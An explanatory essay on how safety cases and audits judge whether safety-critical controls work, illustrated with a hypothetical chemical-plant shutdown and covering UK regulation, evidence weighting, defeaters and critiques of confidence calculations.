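# How safety cases and audits decide whether a safety-critical control has been shown to work

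## What it means to claim that a control works

A safety case is a document that uses evidence and reasoning to argue that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. Companies that run nuclear power stations, chemical works and oil platforms write safety cases, and regulators assess them when deciding whether a plant may operate. An audit is narrower: an auditor compares the safeguards an organisation says it has with a set list of criteria. Much of the work in both consists of making or checking claims that a particular safeguard, such as an alarm or an automatic shutdown, will work when needed.

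In an imaginary chemical plant, the main vessel holds a reaction that gives off heat, and the vessel may burst at 180°C. A sensor measures the temperature, and when the reading passes a limit of 160°C, a program closes the valve that feeds the vessel, which stops the reaction. Overheating is a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm. The sensor, program and valve together form a *control*, which is any technical or human safeguard meant to prevent a hazard, detect it or limit its harm.

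The plant's operator might say four different things about this control:

1. It exists.
2. It has a sound design.
3. It worked when tried.
4. It will work when needed.

An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether the shutdown exists by taking the drawings to the vessel and checking for the sensor, the valve and the right version of the program.

Checking that a design is sound takes analysis, because you can't tell by looking at the hardware. Somebody has to show that 160°C is low enough, given how fast the vessel can heat up. They also have to work out what the program does if a sensor wire breaks and the vessel appears to be cold, and whether a power cut leaves the valve open or shut.

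To say that the shutdown worked when tried, the operator needs a finished control and a trial. Suppose a technician bypasses the sensor and feeds the program a false signal of 165°C, and the valve closes in four seconds. The trial is good evidence that the program and the valve worked that day, but it provides no evidence about the sensor.

The claim that the shutdown will work when needed is about the future, in conditions that nobody chose. The real emergency may come three years later, after two software updates, with a sensor that has drifted and a valve that has not moved for eleven months. Engineers often express such a claim as a *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that a control fails when it is needed. A pfd of 0.001 means one failure in a thousand demands on average. If the vessel overheats once every ten years on average, a shutdown with that pfd fails to stop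 one overheating every ten thousand years on average. An assessor learns very little about the pfd from a single successful trial, since a shutdown that fails half the time would still pass the trial half the time.

These statements do not always imply one another. A badly designed shutdown can pass an easy trial, and a well-designed one can fail because an electrician wired the valve backwards. To believe that the shutdown will work when needed, an assessor wants the inspection, the analysis and the trials together, along with some reason to think that the emergency will resemble the trials.

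The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, expects evidence to build up in roughly this order over the life of a plant. ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (TAG-001), describes a safety case at the early design stage as mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles. Before construction, the operator should demonstrate that the detailed design meets the safety objectives. Before operation, it should demonstrate that the systems important to safety actually function, and should list and justify anything it cannot yet demonstrate. Once the plant is operating, ONR expects fully developed arguments and evidence.

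### From claim to evidence

Suppose the operator of the chemical plant wants to persuade an assessor that the shutdown acts in time. That is a *claim*, a statement about the system or one of its controls that can be true or false. The operator says that in the worst fault the vessel heats by 2°C a second, so it takes ten seconds to go from the 160°C limit to the danger point of 180°C. The operator then makes three smaller claims. The sensor reads at most 2°C low, which delays the shutdown by up to one second. The program responds within a second, and the valve closes within four. These add up to at most six seconds, which is less than ten, so the shutdown acts in time.

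That reasoning, including the sum, is the *argument*. The *evidence* is the observations, measurements, analyses or records that support the smaller claims, such as calibration certificates for the sensor, an analysis of the program's timing, and stopwatch readings from the valve. If the operator simply wrote down the figure of 2°C a second, that figure is an *assumption*, a claim the argument relies on without offering evidence for it.

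Suppose a chemist then changes the catalyst, so that the worst fault heats the vessel by 4°C a second. The plant now has five seconds to shut down, but the shutdown takes five and a half. The vessel reaches 180°C while the valve is still closing, even though every certificate and stopwatch reading in the file is still correct.

The timing argument also doesn't support a claim about the probability of failure on demand (pfd), because it covers only how fast the shutdown is when the system does act. An operator who wants to claim one failure in a thousand demands needs another branch of argument, with evidence about how often the sensor, the program and the valve fail to act at all.

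Real cases have many such branches. The wider term "assurance case" covers security and other critical properties as well as safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which each step uses evidence or lower-level claims to justify one claim, which then supports the step above. Rushby distinguishes reasoning steps from evidential steps. In a reasoning step, claims support another claim, as when the three delays add up to six seconds. In an evidential step, observations support a claim, as when a calibration certificate supports the statement about the sensor, and someone has to judge whether the certificate is good enough.

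Rushby would like every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. All the doubt would then be in the evidential steps, where a reviewer could find it. Rushby calls the proposal radical and is unsure that it is feasible. Hawkins (2025) points out in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that most safety arguments are inductive in practice, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. Hawkins builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument includes "rebuttals", the circumstances in which a claim might not hold. Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate, because Toulmin was addressing disputes in areas like ethics, where people may not agree on the premises.

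A claim's terms must also be defined. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The writer of the case has to specify which pump (the one in a particular design document), what counts as routine use (the user's guide and treatment guidelines) and what "adequately safe" means. Hawkins adds that writing the claim down does not assume it is true; the purpose is to find out whether it is. The structure of the argument can also contain unstated assumptions. Rushby gives the example of an aircraft part that engineers show to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. This shows that the part is safe only if the aircraft has no other mode.

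An audit of the chemical plant might instead start from a written statement that staff test the shutdown every six months and record the result, and from a criterion that requires such tests and records. The auditor would check some of the records, perhaps watch a test, and report whether the plant does what it says. The auditor would consider the worst-case heating rate only if the criteria mentioned it, so the plant could pass with a limit that is too high for the new catalyst. But the audit would be far better at finding out that nobody had run a test since March, which even a well-argued safety case could easily miss. Auditors can also examine safety cases, with mixed results. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, criticized safety case audits that looked at process and not at substance.

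### Who writes the case and who decides

The company that creates the risk, which British regulators call the dutyholder, writes the safety case. Nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from July 2026, puts the prime responsibility for nuclear safety on the holder of the site licence, who cannot delegate it. The licence holder must produce an adequate safety case and should arrange independent review and challenge in proportion to the risk. ONR's inspectors then sample the case, putting most effort where the risk is greatest, and judge for themselves whether it is adequate.

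*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* provide for an additional check by a "verifier", an independent and competent person who examines the parts of an offshore installation that matter most for safety. Those parts include anything whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, and anything meant to prevent one or limit its effect. The definition expressly covers computer programs, so it would include the shutdown software in the example. Verifiers may not examine anything they are or have been responsible for. A public body, the competent authority, decides whether to accept the safety case.

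Wilkinson (2002), writing in *Safety Cases* as an offshore safety official in Australia, explains that once the regulator has accepted the operator's account of how it will run the plant, running it any other way is an offence. According to Wilkinson, the regulator first judges whether the controls "have the capability to work", and then checks that they do work on the installation. Some of that checking happens before acceptance and some in inspections and audits afterwards. The checks are needed because the plant and the paperwork often differ. Wilkinson describes well-run installations with poor safety cases, as well as poor installations with flattering ones.

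### How regulators came to ask for an argument

Older safety law was mostly prescriptive, meaning that it told people what to do. Wilkinson cites British regulations of 1965 under which nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 was an example of goal-setting. It required that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced" and left the factory to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. The safety case grew out of goal-setting, since a company that chooses its own means has to explain why those means are adequate.

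Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. British engineers were writing them for reactor designs in the late 1950s, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 introduced the licensing system that still requires them. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens set out the general principles of the approach. It said that those who create risks are responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals. It also said that precautions should be "reasonably practicable", which means taking their cost into account and accepting a greater expense for a greater risk. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and Britain then planned to require safety reports from hazardous plants. A European directive followed after the Seveso chemical accident of 1976, and British regulations put it into effect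 in 1984.

The offshore industry stayed outside all this until 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases and the government adopted them. Rushby reports that offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. A before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of stricter inspection or the shock of the disaster, but Wilkinson gives an example that shows how a safety case can help. While preparing one for a platform from the 1970s, an operator noticed that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. Writing the case led the company to look for such problems, and it fixed this one without a regulator having to argue for the change.

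Those early cases were largely narrative, and an automatic shutdown exposed the weakness of that approach. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for more of its functions, including the safety-critical shutdown. According to Rushby, the engineers working on the British safety case found no good way to fit a computer system into it, so they required an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Progress was slow, and as late as 1995 researchers who studied industrial cases reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument.

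The Ministry of Defence issued an interim software standard, Def Stan 00-55, in 1991. The full version of 1997 was the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case, according to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from the safety consultancy Adelard. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, from the consultancy Risktec, dates the safety case regime for military equipment in general to 2002.

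In civil aviation, by contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules that a new aircraft must meet, in consultation with the manufacturer, and the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance. Under the main rule for systems, the worse the consequences of a failure, the rarer it must be, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. For software, the FAA accepts compliance with an industry guideline, DO-178, which first appeared in 1982. The current version, DO-178C of 2011, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, covering matters such as reviews, tests and tracing requirements into code.

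Rushby observes that DO-178C does not state why meeting its objectives makes software fit to fly. The committee that wrote it presumably had an argument in mind, but a manufacturer sees only the list of evidence to produce. This matters little while everyone uses the familiar methods. But a manufacturer that wants to use a different method must explain why it is just as good, with no official explanation of the old methods to compare it with. The 2011 revision names an assurance case as one way to present such an explanation.

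### The 2026 guidance

Goal-setting can leave operators unsure when to stop adding evidence. British law requires them to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Industry representatives who helped to develop the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* said it can be hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that this uncertainty sometimes leads to overcautious decisions or extra demonstration. It also makes safety cases longer. Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

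TAG-001 is part of the nuclear regulator's response to a taskforce, commissioned by the prime minister, that called for a "fundamental reset" of how the industry develops safety cases. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR presented the new guide as a step towards safety cases that operators use to run their plants. TAG-001 replaced two earlier guides, TAG-050 on periodic safety review and TAG-051 on the purpose and content of safety cases. The reset concerns length and clarity, and ONR says the standards it expects have not fundamentally changed, apart from new high-level guidance that operators should be open about any use of artificial intelligence in preparing a case.

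ONR defines a safety case in TAG-001 as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life. It does not require any particular notation or the terms "claims", "arguments" and "evidence", as long as an inspector can follow how each connects to the next. The draft principles of July 2026 keep this definition, and ONR (2026) said in its consultation paper that it would publish the final version by the end of the year.

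TAG-001 says a case should be "evidential", meaning that its claims and arguments should rest on verifiable evidence that is relevant and accessible. Of the qualities it lists, this one bears most directly on controls. ONR warns inspectors to look out for poorly supported claims that an operator will act in time, and for unchallenged expert judgement. The case should also identify its key assumptions, the basis for each, and how sensitive the conclusions are to them. If the operator of the chemical plant assumed a heating rate of 2°C a second, it would have to say where the figure came from and show that at 4°C a second the valve closes half a second too late.

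## How the strength of evidence is judged

ONR expects evidence to be verifiable and relevant, but inspectors still have to decide how much a particular test report proves. A reader can easily confuse what a test measured with what the operator would like it to show. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends that safety cases separate the two explicitly. The evidence supports a claim about "something measured", which states what the test found. That claim then supports a second claim, about "something useful", which states what the finding means for the system.

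### From a test report to a useful claim

Suppose the makers of the chemical plant's shutdown program test it against its written requirements. Their report lists every test, its result and the parts of the program that it ran. They want to use the report to show that the program has no unreachable code, meaning instructions that never run in normal operation. For example, a programmer may have written a debugging routine that holds the feed valve open, then disabled it without deleting it. A fault could switch the routine back on, with unpredictable results.

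Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, apply both steps to a report like this. The measured claim is that the tests together ran the whole program, which an assessor can check fairly mechanically from the test records. The useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code, which requires reasoning as well as the records. The tests use the program only in the ways its requirements describe, so if they ran all of it, every part must be reachable in normal use.

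The second step fails if the testers tracked the wrong code. Programmers write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into the executable code that the plant's computer runs. The compiler may add instructions that aren't in the source, so if the testers tracked only the source code, the measured claim can be true while the useful claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a condition to the step, which they call a sideclaim, that the testers must have measured coverage on the executable code.

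A famous failure of the second step comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Staff counted the bullet holes in planes returning from combat, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the eng ​ines had fewer holes because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. He advised adding armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes. A plant's log would mislead in the same way if staff recorded a shutdown only when it worked.

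Evidence can also seem to support a whole claim when it supports only part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, which is red, but you have learned nothing about the card's colour. In the trial where a technician bypassed the sensor and fed the program a false signal, the valve closed. This made it more likely that the sensor, program and valve all work, but only because the program and valve had passed; the trial provided no evidence about the sensor. An assessor should therefore want evidence for every part of a compound claim.

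### Measuring the weight of evidence

Even when both steps are in order, the evidence may be weak. Its strength depends on how much it changes the probability of the claim. The probability of claim C given evidence E, written P(C|E), is not enough to judge this, because it can be high just because the assessor already believed the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several ways to measure this. One, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, compares confidence after the evidence with confidence before it:

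log [ P(C|E) / P(C) ]

Another comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the Second World War, and compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

In both cases, a positive number means the evidence supports the claim, zero means it is irrelevant, and a negative number means it counts against the claim.

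Good's measure shows why evidence has to distinguish a claim from its negation. Suppose an assessor thinks the shutdown is as likely to work as not. A working shutdown would pass a routine test with probability 0.99, but a faulty one would still pass with probability 0.5, because the test is easy. A harder test uses the fastest heating and a worn valve. A working shutdown would pass this test with probability 0.95, and a faulty one with probability 0.05. The table gives the weight of evidence from passing each test, using base-10 logarithms.

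| | Routine test | Searching test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the shutdown works | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a pass if it does not | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | 66% | 95% |
| Keynes's measure | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Good's measure | 0.30 | 1.28 |

The 66% is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.5), and the 95% is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05). A working shutdown is slightly more likely to fail the searching test than the other test, but passing it is much better evidence because a faulty shutdown would rarely pass.

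The two measures can give very different results. If the assessor had been 95% confident before the searching test, a pass would raise that to about 99.7%. Keynes's measure would drop to 0.02, because the assessor's confidence could rise only a little, but Good's would still be 1.28. Good's measure is therefore the better guide to the quality of a test, while Keynes's better reflects how much the test changed a particular assessor's confidence.

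Few assessors can credibly say that a faulty shutdown would pass a test with probability 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough verbal scale instead, on which "neutral" stands for 0.5, "confident" for 0.9 and "very confident" for 0.99. In their example, an expert goes from neutral to confident, which gives 0.26 on Keynes's measure. They call this "rather lukewarm", which seems harsh, because an expert who went from neutral to certain would only score 0.30. Their more useful advice is to try several measures, since the assessor has to estimate something different for each. For Good's measure, the assessor estimates how surprising the test result would be if the shutdown did not work. If it would not be very surprising, the assessor can tell without any calculation that the test has shown little.

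### Why a different kind of evidence helps

Suppose the shutdown passes the routine test, and the operator runs the same test again with the same inputs. It will almost certainly pass again, whether or not it has a fault somewhere else, so the second pass adds almost nothing. (Fresh tests under randomly chosen conditions are more useful, since each one gives a hidden fault another chance to appear.)

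Now suppose the operator turns to static analysis, in which engineers use a tool to examine the program's code without running it. Say that a clean result has probability 0.9 if the shutdown works and 0.2 if it does not, regardless of how the routine test went. Confidence then rises from 66% to 90%. With E1 as the earlier evidence and E2 as the new evidence, the general rule is:

P(C | E1 and E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

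The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises confidence. It is large when the new evidence is unlikely given the earlier evidence alone but likely if the claim is true. When the operator repeats an identical test, both probabilities on the right are close to one, so the factor is too.

More evidence does not always increase confidence. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) cites a result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that a second line of argument can in theory leave an assessor less confident if it casts doubt on something in the first. For instance, a static analysis might reveal that the test equipment had been misreporting which code it ran.

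### Looking for reasons to doubt

Much of the work of judging a safety case is looking for specific reasons it might be wrong, which researchers call *defeaters*. Goodenough and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describe three kinds, using the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. The table adds a second argument, that the plant's feed valve closes within four seconds because a technician timed it.

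| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Harry | The feed valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced British citizenship | The valve took nine seconds last week |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was really born in London | The technician timed a different valve |
| Undercutting | The inference | Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda | The technician timed the valve cold, and it sticks when hot |

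Only a rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. If Harry was born in London, he may well be British, but his supposed birth in Bermuda is no longer a reason to think so. Losing that reason is still a problem for a safety case, because the operator has to justify the claim even if it happens to be true. Undercutting defeaters are perhaps the easiest to miss, since someone who checks the valve's records will find no errors in the records themselves.

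According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), when somebody raises a defeater against a claim, reviewers should treat that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported until someone has investigated the defeater. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the original argument stands. If it confirms the defeater, the writers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system too. They may also openly accept a defeater and leave it in place if they can show that the risk is small enough.

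In one example, an electrician claims that a new light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, is that these three are not enough, because the bulb might work today and burn out next week. On investigation, this objection proves valid. The writer had never decided whether "OK" meant working now or working for some stated period, and has to add claims about the future. Checking only whether the bulb, switch and wiring worked would not have revealed this ambiguity.

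A list of defeaters is only as good as the doubts on it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that the writer record why each doubt is on the list and, if someone later dismisses it, why, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Researchers have also begun to generate defeaters with language models, but people still have to decide which ones are good. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on a set of 171 such defeaters, from assurance cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Reviewers scored each component by hand as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable.

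### Counting the doubts removed

Some engineers build the whole safety case by *eliminative argumentation*. They start from the statement that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why that might be true. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by ruling out the ways in which it might be false.

Goodenough and colleagues combine this with a counting method from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. If the writers of a case have identified n doubts and removed i of them, confidence in the claim is "i out of n", written i/n. In their example, a small program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time that block runs. A single successful test that runs three of the blocks removes three of the four doubts, so confidence in the claim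 is 3/4.

A score of 3/4 means that three of the four doubts have been removed. It doesn't mean that the program has a 75% chance of being free of such errors, because nobody knows anything about the fourth block, which could be very likely to contain one. The fraction also can't be simplified, because 2/4 means that two doubts remain, whereas 1/2 means that only one does. A score of 0/4 means only that no doubts have been removed yet, so it isn't evidence against the claim.

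The score depends on how people divide up the doubts. If the operator of the chemical plant has two doubts about the shutdown, one about the sensor and one about the valve, and has resolved only the first, the score is 1/2. If the operator instead lists nine ways the sensor might fail and rules out each of them, the score becomes 9/10, although nobody has learned anything new about the valve. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a doubt about a failure that could destroy the plant. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that people can always add further reasons for doubt, but say that in practice the number identified at any one time is finite. Even with a finite list, a writer can divide the doubts in a way that raises the score.

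This objection applies much less to the list of doubts than to the fraction. An assessor who reads "the valve may stick when hot: not yet investigated" knows what to ask for next. BlackBerry QNX, whose operating system has to meet industrial and automotive safety standards, switched to eliminative arguments for its 2018 certification. The auditors had been satisfied with its earlier cases, but the company found the new approach let it doubt the structure of an argument as well as the evidence, and thought it made the case "more honest". The company was judging its own work, but it also said the method made it harder to push a weak product through certification, which companies don't often say.

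### When to stop looking

Someone can always raise another doubt about a safety argument, so its writers and reviewers need a rule for when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow one from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. They require the argument to be *indefeasible*, which means that its writers and reviewers have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. Some doubts can remain, as long as people know about them and have good reason to think they don't matter.

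A defeater that remains in the case on these terms is a *residual doubt*. For example, the operator may have designed the shutdown to cope with the failure of one sensor because past experience suggests that this is enough. Two sensors could still fail together, but the operator may accept that doubt after considering how likely the judgement is to be wrong and how bad the worst consequence would be.

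Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks by severity. A doubt is *significant* if it alone poses a risk above the threshold for concern, and the writers must deal with it. A *minor* doubt falls below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. Suppose a static analysis tool can't settle some of its checks and leaves them for people to review, which they may do badly. Ten such checks might be acceptable, but not a hundred. A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if the writers have kept their number and combined severity low enough. Some doubts are *negligible* even in large numbers, such as a tool's complaints about programming style. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the end. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), they insist that people make these decisions consciously and record them in the case.

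This is a good discipline, but a reviewer who can't think of any further doubts may not be able to tell whether none exist or whether they lack the imagination to find them. Wald's colleagues could have studied their bullet holes for a long time and remained confident. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby call the standard "very demanding" and want several kinds of review. Someone must also set the threshold for concern, and a high threshold would exclude many doubts.

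### Calculating confidence in a whole argument

A large safety case may contain thousands of pieces of evidence and steps of reasoning. Some researchers have proposed using a computer to combine them. An engineer would enter a level of confidence for each piece of evidence, and a formula would calculate the confidence in the safety case's main claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used methods that track belief and uncertainty separately, and one used a weighted average.

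Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, reproduced each proposal's example where they could, then altered it to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 proposals. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no example that they could reproduce and the third had one that did not lend itself to alteration.

In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a safety case covered 21 hazards, and one method rated the evidence for the top claim at 0.801 on a scale from zero to one. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about a single hazard with evidence that was almost worthless. The rating fell only to 0.765, and the method still accepted the case, because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. An engineer would want to know why that hazard had such bad evidence before letting anyone switch the system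 on. Graydon and Holloway found the same masking in six of the methods.

In the case with the bad evidence, relabelling 19 of the well-handled hazards as one hazard cut the rating from 0.765 to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence had not changed. Three of the methods were sensitive to this sort of relabelling, so the counting objection applies to them too.

When Graydon and Holloway tested a different method by cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method used a questionnaire to rate the hazard list, and one item was whether there was information on the competence of the people involved. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long and well-documented history of incompetence. Since the information existed, an analyst could answer yes with great confidence, and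 the list would get a high rating.

They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether a critical system may operate, unless there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They did not say that the underlying mathematics was wrong. A defender of such a technique could show that different people get similar answers from it, that it gives similar answers for different but acceptable arguments about the same system, or that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

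Bloomfield and Rushby replied in December 2025 that most of these failures come from calculating a number for an argument that should have been stopped earlier. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first deal with the defeaters and check every step of reasoning, so the badly handled hazard would stop the case before anyone calculated a number. This answers the masking examples well, but it also means the number is reliable only if the reviewers catch the bad evidence, because the formula does not.

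Bloomfield and Rushby also found problems with their own earlier formulas. One multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, so twenty claims at 99% each gave only 82% overall, and removing a claim along with its evidence raised the total. They no longer recommend these formulas for general use. In their new method, the calculation depends on why the claims support the conclusion. For claims about separate hazards, they average the confidence in the claims, weighting each by its hazard's share of the risk.

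One objection to averaging confidence across hazards is that relabelling one hazard as several can raise the average. Suppose there are two equally weighted hazards, with 95% confidence that the operator has dealt with the first and 50% for the second. The average is 72.5%. If the first is split into ten smaller hazards, all at 95%, a plain average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this objection contrived, because a real argument divides in natural places and confidence in the smaller pieces would change accordingly. Their own formula offers a better answer, which is to divide the original hazard's weight among the ten pieces and so keep the average at 72.5%. But someone has to estimate those weights, and an engineer who simply makes all eleven equal will get 90.9% again.

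When two kinds of evidence support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this figure by the confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the final figure is 89.5%.

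This is odd, because testing alone had already given 95%. Nothing in the example suggests that the static analysis cast doubt on the tests, so adding it should not make the operator less confident. Elsewhere in the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby give a cautious formula for overlapping evidence that would keep the answer at 95% or higher. The new method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway published, but a user who follows its worked example can still get an implausible number.

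The harm is limited because Bloomfield and Rushby don't want anyone to accept or reject a system based on these numbers. They recommend using the numbers to compare arguments or to find the parts of a case that need more work. If the top claim needs a probability, such as a pfd below 0.001, they would put it in the claim and support it with statistical evidence. Researchers are still proposing other calculations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence as a mixture of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tried out Assurance 2.0, points out that small doubts about each piece of evidence can add up to a significant one across a large argument, which is useful to know even if nobody trusts the exact total.

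### Confirmation bias, and whether reviews find real faults

All of this assumes that people look hard for reasons to doubt their own systems. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as hazard analysis traditionally does.

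Supporters of safety cases have largely accepted that confirmation bias is a danger and have tried to guard against it. Bloomfield and colleagues present defeaters as one safeguard. Eliminative argumentation comes close to what Leveson asked for, since its writers begin with the claim that the system is unsafe. But the people raising doubts often work for the company that wants the case to succeed, and they can satisfy the method by listing doubts they already know how to answer. Independent reviewers have less reason to do this, and regulators have even less.

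Supporters disagree about whether assessors should see the developers' doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby report their colleague Shankar's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and some people think assessors should judge the finished argument independently of its developers. Others want assessors to see which doubts the developers considered and how they resolved them. Both views have merit, and an assessor could combine them by writing down some doubts before opening the developers' list and then comparing the two.

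Reviewing an argument is hard work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers who have to dig through documents to work out what the argument is, and who may comment on its presentation and neglect its substance. The argument's writers may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

William Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in safety cases from industry and, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), sorted them into types so that other reviewers could recognise them. This supports reading arguments closely, but it is weaker evidence that doing so prevents accidents, because a system can be safe even when the argument for it contains a fallacy. An unsafe system can also pass review if its argument contains no fallacies but rests on wrong evidence.

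People also do not judge arguments very consistently. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated the strength of conclusions on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same conclusion twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument. Experienced assessors might be more consistent, but the study did not test any.

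Even supporters of safety cases admit there is little evidence that they make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, raised this problem in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021). Comparing accident rates with and without safety cases would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and companies keep most safety cases confidential. Testing whether reviews catch faults would be much easier. Researchers could plant known errors in the reasoning and evidence of realistic safety cases, then count how many the reviewers find.

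## How much credit an untested control receives

Suppose the chemical plant adds a second control. If the vessel keeps heating after the feed valve should have closed, a separate program injects an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. Engineers have reviewed the design, but nobody has run the system. The operator still wants to count it when calculating how often the vessel will burst.

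A control's *credit* is the amount of risk reduction that a safety analysis attributes to it. Without tests, most of the injection system's credit would come from assumptions, so an assessor would have to decide how far to trust them.

### Keeping track of assumptions

A conclusion that depends on an assumption holds only if the assumption does. The timing argument for the shutdown assumed that the vessel heats by at most 2°C a second, and the argument no longer held after a chemist changed the catalyst. To avoid this, an operator can record each assumption along with its basis, its owner and its effect on the result.

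The basis for the heating rate might be laboratory measurements on the current catalyst. The owner should be someone who will hear about a new catalyst before the plant uses it, which probably rules out the consultant who wrote the figure down. In its draft principles of July 2026, ONR applies similar reasoning to the whole safety case, which it says should belong to the people directly responsible for safety.

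To see how much the result depends on the assumed heating rate, the operator varies the rate until the argument fails. With the delays given for the sensor, program and valve, the shutdown acts in time at any heating rate below 3.6°C a second. The true rate could therefore be 50% higher than assumed without causing harm, but at twice the assumed rate the vessel would burst. ONR's draft calls this kind of sudden change a "cliff-edge" effect and asks operators to show that a small change in an assumption would not cause a disproportionate increase in risk.

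The operator can then try to confirm the assumption by measuring how fast the real mixture heats in the worst fault, or turn it into a limit on use, such as a rule against any catalyst that could heat the vessel by more than 3°C a second. ONR expects a safety case to identify these limits, along with any maintenance and testing the case depends on. A limit works only if the people choosing catalysts know about it and somebody checks that they follow it.

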